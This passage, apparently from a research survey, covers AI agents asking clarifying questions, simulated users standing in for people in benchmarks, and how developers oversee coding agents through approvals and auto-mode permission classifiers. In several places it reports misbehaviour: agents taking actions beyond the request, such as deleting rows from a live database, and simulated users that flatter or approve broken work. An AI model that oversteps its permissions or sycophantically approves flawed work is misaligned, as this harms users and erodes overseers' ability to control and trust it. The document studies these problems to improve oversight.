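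Feedback hides much of this weakness. The three models' first plans had average losses between 0.60 and 0.82, but after revisions all three averaged between 0.42 and 0.45. Even GLM-5.3 Flash, which hardly asked anything, improved from 0.98 to 0.62 because the operator rejected its plans. A benchmark that scored only final plans would miss most of the differences in how well agents ask. Feedback also comes too late for some mistakes. If the clinic's agent deletes the wrong accounts, it may be unable to restore them after the engineer complains.

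In a separate stage of the study, 19 people played the operator in 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks, always with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. In these sessions, 33% of the agent's first plans were unworkable, compared with 6% when the request included all the facts. After revisions, the share of unworkable plans fell from 33% to 8%.

The participants' replies were about a third shorter than those of an ordinary simulated user. The two differed most after the agent proposed a wrong plan. In 43% of their replies to such plans, participants rejected the plan or hinted at a problem without giving the fact that would correct it, compared with 7% for the simulated user. A person might write "that won't work" without mentioning that vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00, so the agent has to ask again.

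The participants weren't experts in routing or staffing, but they had the hidden facts in front of them and a tool that checked each plan, so they could easily have looked up the facts they left out. A busy engineer might also leave facts out, or might explain more because the outcome matters to them.

Tang and colleagues used these sessions to build a more realistic simulated operator, which leaves out the correcting fact 48% of the time. The results for the four models come from tests with this operator, so the study has direct evidence of how people answer one agent but only simulated evidence of how the four models compare.

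Most of the hidden information is facts about the day, such as a truck breaking down that morning. A principal model trained on the operator's past choices couldn't supply these facts, however well it had learned the operator's preferences. An agent that sent all its questions to such a model would get plausible answers but miss the facts.

### What history settles and what it leaves open

An agent can also waste questions on things it could have learned from the person's past. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can tell which missing details to infer and which to ask about. It has 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps. The phone belongs to an invented user, Jordan Avery, and the agent can read a log of 3,051 things Jordan has done.

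For example, Jordan asks the agent to book the usual restaurant for tomorrow. The log shows which restaurant is usual, so the agent shouldn't ask. But it doesn't show what time Jordan wants to eat or how many people are coming. Only Jordan, played by Claude Sonnet 5, can supply those details.

The best of seven models, Claude Opus 5, completed 92% of the required actions but got everything right on only 48% of tasks. It asked for 44% of the details that only Jordan could supply, while the other models asked for 11% to 26%. Of the models' requests, 60% to 77% were for something they needed and hadn't already requested.

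Ning and colleagues read through failed attempts to see what went wrong. Sometimes the agent recognised that a detail was missing and guessed anyway. One model often considered asking in its reasoning, then decided against it. In other cases the agent never noticed that there was a decision to make. When Jordan asked for a round trip without giving dates, one agent left the dates the app had filled in. *The Decision Packet* does not preselect any answers because of this same risk.

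Agents reacted better to obstacles they could see. When Jordan's preferred option was unavailable, they asked 2.3 times as many questions as usual. The clinic's agent meets no such obstacle when it assumes a two-year retention period, because the deletion script will run without an error even with the wrong number.

More history helped one model, Qwen3.8-27B, infer details, but it didn't help the model ask the necessary questions. The model got 35% of the inferable details right with no history and 63% with the 50 most relevant events from Jordan's log. The full log brought no further gain. With more history, the model also asked fewer needless questions, but the share of necessary details it asked for fell from 33.6% with no history to 21.2% with the full log.

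In a principal model, a long record of the engineer's decisions should help the agent stop asking how to name tables, but it could also make the agent less likely to ask about retention, even if the engineer has never made a decision about it.

Claude Sonnet 5 did better when it had to look for unresolved details and ask about them in a separate step before starting the task. It asked for 85% of the details only Jordan could supply, up from 26%, and its success rate rose from 39% to 54%. It also asked more needless questions, so the share of its requests that were useful fell from 60% to 43%. The agent sent about eight more messages for each additional success. If each message cost the user $5, the extra step would be worthwhile whenever getting a task right was worth more than about $39. Many tasks on a phone aren't worth that much, but a plan for deleting medical records probably is.

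The design makes it unusually clear when an agent can infer a preference and when it must ask. Where the log gave only weak evidence of a preference, Ning and colleagues revised it until the evidence was sufficient. A real engineer's old code and messages, though, will often suggest an answer without confirming it. Because every task belongs to the same invented person, the benchmark can compare agents but can't show how well they would adapt to different people.

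### Remembering how to ask, and asking ahead

An agent could also use history to learn how a person wants to be asked. Some people prefer one question at a time and others a numbered list, and many want to approve certain actions but not others. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents remember 14 such preferences. Its four simulated users are based on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*, with the names changed so that models couldn't rely on prior knowledge of the shows. Over 99 sessions covering four simulated months, the users never stated their preferences directly and only reacted to what the agent did.

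At the end, agents without memory chose the right setting 49.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for random choice. A file of notes that the agent read in full raised this to 59.2%. Three systems that searched past conversations for relevant passages stayed at about 50%. Agents that were told the right setting chose it almost every time.

The search systems usually failed because they retrieved what the user and agent had worked on, but rarely the user's complaint about how the agent had behaved. In a sample of final tests, the agent received a useful preference in 7 of 334 cases with the search systems and in 60 of 111 with the notes.

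The notes caused a different problem when users wanted one thing at work and another in private life. Agents with notes often applied a preference from one context to the other, and they got both right in only 14% of these cases, compared with 22% for agents without memory. If the clinic's engineer says "stop asking me about this" after the fifth question on table names, an agent with notes might also stop asking about deletions. The experiment covered only four television characters, so it shows that this kind of failure can happen but can't be used to estimate how often it would happen with real people.

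Answers can also be useful long after the task that prompted the question. In *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, Wang and colleagues give an example in which asking about a preference carries a penalty of 0.15 and knowing it improves each relevant task by 0.05. An agent that considers only the current task will never ask, because asking would leave it 0.10 worse off. Over four tasks, however, the answer is worth 0.20. Asking is worthwhile if the agent expects to use the answer more than three times.

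One experiment simulated agents doing 16 kinds of task, such as booking flights and scheduling meetings. Over 20 tasks, about a third of the preferences worth asking about were worth it only because the agent could reuse the answers in later tasks. Agents that considered only the current task learned 5% of these preferences, while agents that estimated future use learned 80%. Agents that asked about everything they didn't know did worse than agents that never asked, as did agents that relied on a language model's opinion of what was most worth knowing.

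This supports asking the engineer a few questions mainly to improve the principal model. But the simulated users had fixed profiles, and the software had an exact measure of how useful each answer was. A real engineer may change their mind, or give an answer that is right for one project but not the next.

### Helping people find out what they want

In all of these benchmarks, the user can answer as soon as the agent asks the right question. The 25 people in the sweater experiment often couldn't answer until they were given examples or an explanation. Saracay and colleagues used that finding to build CoShop, a benchmark in which an agent has to help a shopper form preferences.

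The 300 shoppers in CoShop are simulations based on real people's records of buying clothes or rating films and books. Each shopper's target is the last item the real person bought or rated highly. At the start, the shopper is aware of only a few preferences. A question from the agent can bring out some of the others, but the rest require an example or a technical explanation. The researchers assigned preferences to these groups by comparing each person's past choices with the whole catalogue. After up to five exchanges, the agent recommends five items and the shopper picks one, using only the preferences formed by then.

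Claude Sonnet 4.6 led shoppers to the target in 94% of cases when it had all their preferences from the start, but in only 28% when it had to learn them through conversation. GPT-5.2 reached 57% when it could learn every preference by asking questions, and 28% when some preferences emerged only through examples or explanations. None of the five models offered technical explanations unprompted, and GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to ask shoppers to confirm something they had already made clear.

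Sometimes an agent recommended the target item and the shopper still didn't choose it. For clothes, GPT-5.2 included the target among its five recommendations 65% of the time, but shoppers picked it only 56% of the time. Some shoppers didn't yet know their own preferences well enough to tell the target apart from the other items, and some of the agents' descriptions left out important features.

Saracay and colleagues also gave two older models the shoppers' past ratings. Both models scored lower with this history in all three product areas, although the paper describes the gains as minimal. Most of the drops were small, but the largest, for GPT-4.1 mini on films, was from 46% to 24%. Shoppers also formed fewer preferences during these conversations. As in iPrefBench, agents that had more history may have made less effort to find out what it didn't cover.

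Showing complete options helped more. The researchers replaced the agents' descriptions of example items with ones that listed every feature in the catalogue. With GPT-4.1 mini, shoppers then formed 61% of their preferences instead of 44%, and picked the target 46% of the time instead of 36%. With the other model, gpt-oss-120b, they picked the target 30% of the time instead of 19%.

Part of this gain follows from the rules of the simulation. A simulated shopper notices every feature in a description, never gets tired and never forgets a preference. A person shown a sweater with dozens of listed features might read only the first five. The experiment with people supports the more modest claim that examples and explanations help them state a preference. It didn't test whether they can use a full list of features, or whether they were happy with the choice later.

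For the clinic, it would mean showing the engineer two retention policies side by side instead of asking "how many years?". Each policy would list the storage cost, the legal minimum and who could open the records. The engineer might then realise that they care more about who has access than about the number of years. A principal model that answered "two years" on the engineer's behalf would not give them that chance.

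Every shopper in CoShop has a target before the conversation begins, and without that target CoShop could not measure whether such help works. An engineer who forms a view on retention while comparing the two policies starts without one.

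## Experiments in which a model answers in the person's place

Jordan Avery, CoShop's shoppers and most of the other users in these benchmarks are language models. Developers test and train agents with simulated users because people are slow and expensive. This practice is the closest thing to a large trial of automated answering, and researchers have recently begun to compare simulated users with people doing the same job.

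### How a test with a simulated user works

The best-studied example is τ-bench, a benchmark from 2024 with 115 customer-service tasks at an online shop and 50 at an airline. Each task has four steps:

1. The simulated user receives a written brief that the agent never sees. It might ask for a one-way flight from New York to Seattle and set some conditions.
2. The agent receives the company's policies and tools for reading and changing its database.
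3. The two exchange messages. The agent has to ask for what it needs, and the simulated user answers from the brief.
4. Software compares the final database with the one outcome that counts as correct, and checks that the agent's messages contain any information the brief requested. The agent scores 1 or 0.

The score covers only the agent. If the simulated user gives everything away in its first message, the agent can still score 1.

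### People in the simulated user's seat

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people recruited online take the place of the simulated user. These people worked from the same briefs on all 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The researchers then had 31 language models do the same job.

The models gave more information at the start than people did. A simulated customer might open with a full name, email address, order number and date, where a person would just ask for help with a return. The models were also more polite and less blunt. GPT-4o used polite phrases in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. When a conversation went badly, people complained more, while GPT-4o more often suggested trying something else.

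The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that took the person's place, and the highest rate was 77.8%. It succeeded less often with four models trained to imitate users or sound human than it did with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to those models' difficulty following the briefs.

Participants also rated the agent afterwards. GPT-5.1, the model the researchers examined most closely, gave much higher ratings than the participants did for how human the agent seemed and willingness to use it again, but slightly lower ratings for whether it had completed the task.

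Zhou, Sun and colleagues conclude that simulated users create an "easy mode" for agents. They are probably right, but the true gap may be smaller than 14 points, because the participants were playing a role too. If a participant overlooks a condition in the brief, the agent fails, whereas a real customer who never mentions a condition may not care about it. Participants considered 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0 successful.

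Changing the prompt didn't reliably make models behave more like people. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to act more like the participants on 50 tasks, some of its habits moved closer to theirs, but its overall similarity to them fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) tested descriptions based on real users. These brought agents' success closer to the human rate when GPT or Gemini played the user, but a Llama model came closest with no description.

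### Which model answers, and for whom

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the user. The agent's success rate on the shop tasks was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Changing the simulated user therefore moved the score by about nine points, enough that a developer comparing two agents would normally conclude that one was better.

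They also recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks. The tasks covered six levels of difficulty, from those the agent had never solved in five attempts with a simulated user to those it had always solved. By design, its average success rate with the simulated user was 50%. With American participants it was 45.2%, but the differences were larger at some levels of difficulty and went in both directions. The agent succeeded with Americans 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never solved with the simulated user, and 39.0% of the time on tasks it had solved 60% of the time with the simulated user.

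Chance explains some of the first gap. An agent that solves a task one time in five will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the "impossible" tasks were hard but solvable. Chance explains the second gap less well, although each level had only three tasks.

The simulated user was a worse substitute for some groups than for others. The average gap between the agent's success rate with simulated users and with real people was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among participants aged 18 to 34, the gap was 13.0 points for SAE speakers and 18.9 for both AAVE speakers and Indian participants. The agent also succeeded less often with AAVE speakers (39.4% of the time) than with SAE speakers (50.6%). If the same holds for principal models, people who write differently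 from the model's default would be represented less faithfully, and might also get worse work from the agent.

The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people to see who was at fault. With simulated users, the agent was at fault in 48.9% and the user in 40.0%. With people, the agent was at fault in 24.5% and the user in 62.2%. A developer who tests only with simulated users will therefore see many of the agent's mistakes but fewer of the misunderstandings that happen with people.

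### Testing the simulated users

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tests whether simulated users follow their instructions, including waiting for the agent to ask before disclosing information. Seven models played the user on 375 tasks, always with GPT-5.5 as the agent. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote several checks for each task and judged whether the simulated user passed all of them.

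In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the simulated user had broken its instructions. The most common fault was disclosing information too early, which happened 480 times but lowered the agent's success rate by only about four points on average. Departing from the goal happened 134 times and lowered success by about 51 points. The success rate therefore reflects departures from the goal much more than early disclosure. Early disclosure still affected the agent's behavior. In successful conversations, agents with over-sharing users made about one fewer tool call and asked fewer questions, yet received the same reward. An agent trained with such users could learn that it doesn't need to ask questions.

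The checks miss some faults. Telecom tasks sometimes require the user to take an action, such as switching off airplane mode, which software can verify. Simulated users left out a required action in 54 conversations, and 23 of those passed every check. *ARGUS* (2026) found even more faults with other simulators, with violations in 48.1% to 60.6% of successful conversations. In some of these, the simulated user gave in unconditionally when the agent struggled.

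Other studies are more reassuring. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), annotators found only 4 of 194 conversations in which the simulated user made an error that could stop a competent agent from succeeding. That count wouldn't include oversharing, though, because oversharing makes a task easier. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), changing the simulated user's model hardly affected the agent's score, but this doesn't show that simulated users resemble people, since different models could share the same unrealistic habits. In *SAGE* (2025), simulated users exposed more bugs in agents than real conversations did, especially when the simulator knew what information the agent could draw on, so simulated users are useful for finding faults in software.

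Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, checked whether existing evaluation suites gave a simulated user lower scores after it was deliberately broken. They broke it in ten ways, for example by changing its goal, removing its requirements or telling it to approve broken work. SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six of the ten faults, and VISTA detected five.

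All three missed favouritism, where the simulated user excused one agent's errors and praised its work more warmly, even though this changed how the agents ranked. The suites' combined scores also tended to be higher for simulated users that approved broken work, possibly because an agreeable user produces a smooth, consistent conversation.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' suite detected all ten faults, but they chose both the faults and the suite. Its measure of behaviour across many sessions perfectly separated normal users from those that approved broken work when every session had the fault, but did slightly worse than a coin toss when only half the sessions had it. A principal model that approves bad work only some of the time could be similarly hard to catch.

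### Learning how developers behave

Developers also train agents with simulated users, so the way those simulated users behave can affect how an agent later treats people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trained assistants with different simulators, had people judge the assistants, and concluded that simulators should be based on real human behaviour.

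*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoInteract, a method in which a language model answers in a software developer's place. The model reads part of a recorded session between a developer and a coding agent, then predicts the developer's next message. An evaluator compares the prediction with the real message, and software uses the result to improve the model's instructions. The model also writes a profile of each developer's habits, such as how vague their requests are, how often they object and how often they change their requirements. It then invents more profiles with the same combinations of habits.

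The simulated developers then present existing programming tasks over several messages, with clarifications, corrections and changes of mind. AutoInteract keeps a conversation if it seems realistic and the task is hard for the agent but solvable by a stronger model. The agent trains on these conversations, and automated tests score its final answer.

Li and colleagues trained two sizes of the Qwen3.5 model. The table compares the trained models with the same models before training and with versions trained on the original tasks, in which one message contains all the information.

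| Model and test | Before training | Original tasks | AutoInteract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, coding problems over several messages | 23.0% | 36.7% | 43.2% |
| Large model, coding problems over several messages | 37.2% | 38.0% | 50.6% |
| Small model, changes to existing software | 6.0% | 17.0% | 20.6% |
| Large model, changes to existing software | 34.9% | 27.1% | 38.5% |

Most of this improvement remained when a generic simulated user replaced the ones modelled on real developers. Across three tests, the small model averaged 34.0 with the full method, 32.0 with the generic user, and 28.2 when the tasks came in a single message. Practice with conversations seems to matter more than whose behaviour the conversations imitate.

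The agents also needed more correction after training. On the software tasks, a measure of the user's corrections rose from 3.78 to 6.58 for the small model and from 2.91 to 3.44 for the large one. This may be because the trained agents got far enough to need detailed feedback, but it is a poor result if the aim is to save the user time. The corrections came from a simulated user, so the experiment can't show whether real developers would find the agents easier to work with.

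### What applies to a model of one person

AutoInteract's profiles describe how a developer talks, but not what that developer would choose. The simulated developer bases the content of its answers on the reference solution and the tests, which it reads privately. For the clinic, the equivalent would be a model given a description of how bluntly the engineer writes and a copy of the finished deletion policy. A principal model has to supply the policy decisions without that document.

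Most of the other simulated users have a similar advantage, because their brief or profile states the goal. They also usually represent a generic customer, unlike digital twins of named people. Success in simulating them is therefore weak evidence that a model could answer for the clinic's engineer. Failure is stronger evidence that it could not, because a model that departs from a written brief is unlikely to follow unwritten wishes more faithfully.

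Results for a population can also hide failures to represent individuals. *MIMESIS* (2026) trained a simulator that reproduced agents' success with people much more closely than GPT-5.5 did, with an average gap of 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.188 for GPT-5.5. But when Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested six simulators on 351 real sessions, the same simulator was the worst at preserving each user's goals, requirements and manner. It scored 61 out of 100, while the others scored between 74 and 84. It had less information than some of the others, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

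In one of those researchers' examples, a beginner wanted help starting a YouTube channel but had no topic. The person rejected the agent's first ideas, then chose alternate history. A simulated version of the same person, talking to another agent, chose internet mysteries and approved a name and logo to match. Two existing suites gave the simulation full marks for keeping to the user's goal, but the new suite rated the different topic as a major departure.

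Neither verdict seems quite right. The real person had no topic in mind at the start and might have chosen internet mysteries in the second conversation too. The session records the person's choice after hearing particular suggestions, and it can't show what they would have chosen after hearing others. The same would be true of an engineer's choice between two years and seven.

Early disclosure, the most common fault in UserProxyBench, means that the model volunteers information before it is asked. This spoils the measurement in a test, but it matters much less in actual use, where it is a problem mainly when the model volunteers a preference the person doesn't have. For example, if the clinic's agent asks how long to keep records and the model adds that the engineer wants the backups encrypted, the plan may improve, provided the engineer does want that.

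### When the questions are meant to expose a bad plan

Compliance is a more serious fault, particularly in a grilling session, where the questions give the user a chance to object. Suppose the agent asks forty-six questions and recommends an answer to each, and the engineer would reject five of the recommendations. A model that accepts all of them matches the engineer 89% of the time but catches none of the five. A model that rejects those five, along with eight that the engineer would accept, matches only 83% of the time.

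If each bad recommendation would cost $400, the five that the first model lets through would cost $2,000. If the second model passes all thirteen rejected recommendations to the engineer at $5 each, the reviews would cost $65. The more useful measure here is how many of the engineer's objections the model would have raised, and how many needless ones it would have added.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) cites an analysis in which people corrected or interrupted AI assistants 44% of the time. The evidence that simulated users object less is consistent but indirect. Zhou, Sun and colleagues counted words and phrases across whole conversations, so they didn't measure how users reacted to particular mistakes. In Tang and colleagues' planning tasks, people often rejected a wrong plan without supplying the missing fact, which simulated users rarely did.

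Zhou, Hsu and colleagues give a clearer example from the YouTube sessions. The user had asked for a logo and a banner. One agent delivered the image files, and another delivered only text prompts for making them elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect", although it was instructed to base acceptance on evidence. In another session, the simulated user approved an image with a much lower resolution than the 8K its profile required.

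Telling the model to be more critical could make it find fault with good work. One of the ten deliberate faults turned a user's annoyance with one agent into a permanent trait, so the simulated user kept criticising work that met every requirement. As the off-switch game implies, a model that rejects everything gives the agent no more information than one that accepts everything.

### When the same model asks and answers

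The agent that asks and the model that answers may also make the same mistakes. If both miss that deleting an account cancels a patient's refund, the agent won't ask about the refund and the model won't mention it. The engineer might have noticed the problem while answering a related question.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives some support for this worry. It measured how often two models chose the same answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models that had the same developer, had the same architecture, or were more accurate individually. Choosing an answerer from another company should therefore help, but the benefit may shrink as models improve.

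Agreement between the two models is less reassuring if they tend to make the same errors. Suppose the agent's recommendation is wrong 10% of the time. If the answerer misses one in ten of those errors, a wrong recommendation gets through 1% of the time. If it misses six in ten because it reasons the same way as the agent, that rises to 6%. A model of a particular engineer wouldn't necessarily avoid this, since Peng and colleagues' twins gave answers closer to a generic model's than to the person's own.

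This evidence comes from test questions with right answers, not from grilling sessions. When Seshadri and colleagues used GPT-4o as both agent and user, scores varied less between runs than with the other models they tried. They suggest that similar models may produce steadier results, but three runs per model are too few to show this, and steady scores could reflect either good communication or shared mistakes. A direct test would plant flaws in a set of plans, have the same agent ask about each plan, and compare how many flaws remain when the answers come from the same model, a different model or the person who knows the project.

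## Coding agents in use: which decisions developers keep

People who know a project answer coding agents' questions every day. Anthropic says that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. The company can see what they approve, reject and interrupt. These records come from real work, unlike the experiments with simulated users, but they don't include the users' reasons.

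### Approvals, interruptions and questions

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked its user to approve each action, such as editing a file or running a command. Users could also let it run without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined what they chose in late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of them, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.)

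Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder calls the rise in interruptions slight, and experienced users who no longer check every action interrupt the agent in fewer than one turn in ten. The difference between new and experienced users may also reflect who keeps using the tool. The approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start.

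Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for half a million stops:

| Why the agent stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
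| To ask for credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

A principal model could not replace the user in the last two cases, which make up almost a quarter of the stops, because they concern access and permission. Test results are facts, so predicting what the user would say can't replace them either. A principal model could help most with choices between approaches, but only where the developer already has a preference. The data don't separate those choices from ones the developer hasn't yet made. Anthropic also acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

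People interrupted the agent most often to correct it or supply missing technical context (32% of interruptions), and rarely to change the requirements (5%).

### When a model rules on permission requests

In August 2026, Anthropic began to replace most of these approvals with decisions by a model. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a classifier that checks each action and allows or blocks it. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review. A separate agent reviews requests to act outside the *sandbox*, the restricted environment in which Codex normally works. It approves about 99% of them, and sessions stop for a person roughly 200 times less often than with manual approval.

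These reviewers mainly check whether an action is dangerous or goes beyond the user's request. They don't predict what this particular user would say, so they aren't principal models.

To compare auto mode with human approval, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers rejected about 17% of those shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. They caught six commands that auto mode allowed, so using both checks would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

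These are the vendor's own figures. The testers had no project of their own to protect, so developers at work may be more careful. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose which mode to use, so differences in their tasks may explain part of this gap.

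In its documentation, OpenAI calls Auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Turning it on doesn't let the agent write to more folders or give it network access. The developer still sets those limits, and the reviewer can approve requests only because the developer chose to use it. That choice resembles the specific, advance consent that agency law allows.

Those limits apply whatever the model concludes it may do. Suppose the clinic's agent is allowed to delete test accounts and concludes that this covers old patient accounts too. That conclusion doesn't give it permission to delete them, whether it misunderstood its limits or disregarded them.

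### Whether an approval was a decision

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Developers therefore seem to keep more control over how the agent approaches a task than over its individual steps. Reviewing a plan also resembles a grilling session much more than approving a command does.

A usage log can't show how much thought went into an approval, though. If 97% of the commands are harmless, a developer who reads each one carefully will approve almost as many as a developer who never reads them. Anthropic's test could distinguish the two because it included a command that a careful reader should have rejected. Ordinary logs seldom identify such commands.

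A principal model trained on logs could match users on 97% of permission prompts by always answering "yes", without using any information about them. The same strategy would match them on 61% of plans and miss every objection. Rejected plans probably contain more useful information about a developer's preferences, although a user may reject a plan just to change one detail.

Users' settings are similarly ambiguous. Anthropic says that 62% of users have turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Some of these users presumably decided to trust the agent with a class of actions, while others just wanted the prompts to stop. The setting may well count as permission in both cases, since the user communicated it to the agent, but it is weak evidence of whether the user would approve a particular command.

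### What developers say they keep

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about their habits with coding agents and the reasons for them. When respondents chose to work without an agent, 59% did so because they could do the task faster or more easily themselves, and 38% because guiding the agent would take more effort than doing the task. But 51% wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill.

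A better principal model wouldn't change that last reason, because these developers want to do the thinking themselves. In the decision theory, answering a question has a cost, *c*. If a developer gains more from thinking about a question than the time is worth, *c* is negative, and the agent should ask even if it can predict the answer perfectly. The clinic's engineer might feel this way about the retention policy, which they will have to defend, but probably not about table names.

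When they did use an agent, respondents rated how independently it worked on 11 kinds of activity. The share who gave it high autonomy was 53% for testing and 51% for documentation, but 39% for security and compliance and 34% for planning. But the activity explained only 2.1% of the variation in ratings, while the developer's overall tendency explained 27.6%. The remaining 70% may include measurement error and differences in how individual developers treat particular activities. So a standard list of tasks to delegate would suit few developers, and a single autonomy setting for each developer would also miss much of the variation.

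Respondents who intervened did so because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they requested (51%). Only 34% intervened because it was about to run a risky command. When asked when an agent should check in, 65% said it should for changes to critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% said it should when instructions are ambiguous.

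Respondents were less careful with permissions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among the others, 67% did, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% compared with 43%). This association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests.

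Approving a familiar, harmless action without studying it can be reasonable, so these figures don't measure mistakes. They are also self-reported, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions, discarding most of the others because people had finished the survey suspiciously fast. But half of the respondents said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and a log would record those approvals as agreement.

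Wu and colleagues also asked what would make developers give agents more autonomy. Of 175 answers, 66% mentioned reliability, and 59% mentioned limits on the agent's actions or a way to see or undo them. One respondent wanted to set exactly what the agent could change or delete "without having to supervise every action". Permission given in advance like this doesn't require the agent to predict the developer's answers.

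### How developers supervise agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) argue in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that much of the important supervision happens before the agent starts. They interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, when agents were less capable than they are now. Twelve worked at the same company as the researchers, who list Microsoft as their employer.

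The developers set limits beforehand, for example by listing files the agent must never delete. They then planned the work with the agent, divided it into small tasks and reviewed the results. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, perhaps because the tasks were short. In Wu and colleagues' survey a year later, 57% of respondents said they watched the output and intervened when necessary.

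One developer had learned not to leave an agent alone with a whole project. It would make an important technical decision in one part, forget it hours later and decide differently in another. Written plans help because they record what the developer has decided, but it's hard to know how much to write. Developers take many requirements for granted, such as security and ease of maintenance, and often don't discover that the agent needed an instruction until it has gone wrong.

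Developers used shortcuts to review the agent's finished work. They treated its plan as an accurate account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the changes for anything odd. Dhanorkar and colleagues consider these shortcuts necessary because there is more code than anyone can read.

Developers also tended to trust the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier, and said the lines "looked legit". That developer approved the code but had little basis for rejecting it. Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, though both agents can make the same mistake.

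### Learning when to check in

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype coding agent that uses a developer's past responses to decide which actions need approval. The agent keeps firm rules separate from what it learns.

A developer can give Hedwig rules in plain language. In one demonstration, the developer tells it never to write to the folder that holds live settings. Hedwig turns this into a *hard constraint*, which ordinary software enforces whatever the language model outputs. The developer also asks it to reuse existing code where possible. Hedwig stores this as *behavioural guidance*, text that it adds to the model's prompt when relevant. Before saving each rule, Hedwig shows the developer how it has classified it.

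For each action that the hard constraints allow, a small statistical model then calculates a score from 13 features. These include the size of the change, how much of the software it could affect, whether it involves security and how often the developer has approved or denied similar actions. The model is a logistic regression, which has the general form

*score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₃x₁₃))*

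Each *x* is a feature, each *w* is its weight, and *b* is a constant. The score lies between 0 and 1, and a higher score favours going ahead. After each decision, Hedwig adjusts the weights so that its next score for a similar action is closer to what the developer chose. If the clinic's engineer approves five edits to a helper file and denies three changes to the deletion script, Hedwig should ask less about the helper file and more about the deletion script. The engineer can also withdraw trust in one area without erasing the rest.

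In the demonstration, the agent silently takes actions that score above 0.90, takes those between 0.20 and 0.90 but lists them in a summary afterwards, and stops to ask only about those below 0.20. The developer had requested fewer interruptions for low-risk work, but 0.20 is still a very low threshold. If the score were the true chance that the developer would approve, and an interruption cost $5, going ahead at a score of 0.20 would make sense only when a mistake would cost less than $6.25.

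Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small programming tasks with 11 changes in total. They trained it on invented histories for a cautious developer and a permissive one, and had Claude Opus 4.7 judge which changes each would want to review. For the cautious developer, Hedwig asked about six changes, including all four that the judge picked. Claude Code, which was given the same preferences in written instructions, asked about only two of the four. For the permissive developer, the judge picked no changes and Claude Code asked about none, but Hedwig asked about four.

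Hedwig's behaviour differed by only two check-ins between the two histories. The test involved no real developers and ran each setup only once. The paper's table of learned weights is also puzzling. By its stated convention, a positive shift makes approval more likely, yet the weight on risky kinds of change rose by 0.24 for the cautious developer and fell by 0.33 for the permissive one. Either the table has the sign wrong or Hedwig learned the opposite of what it should have.

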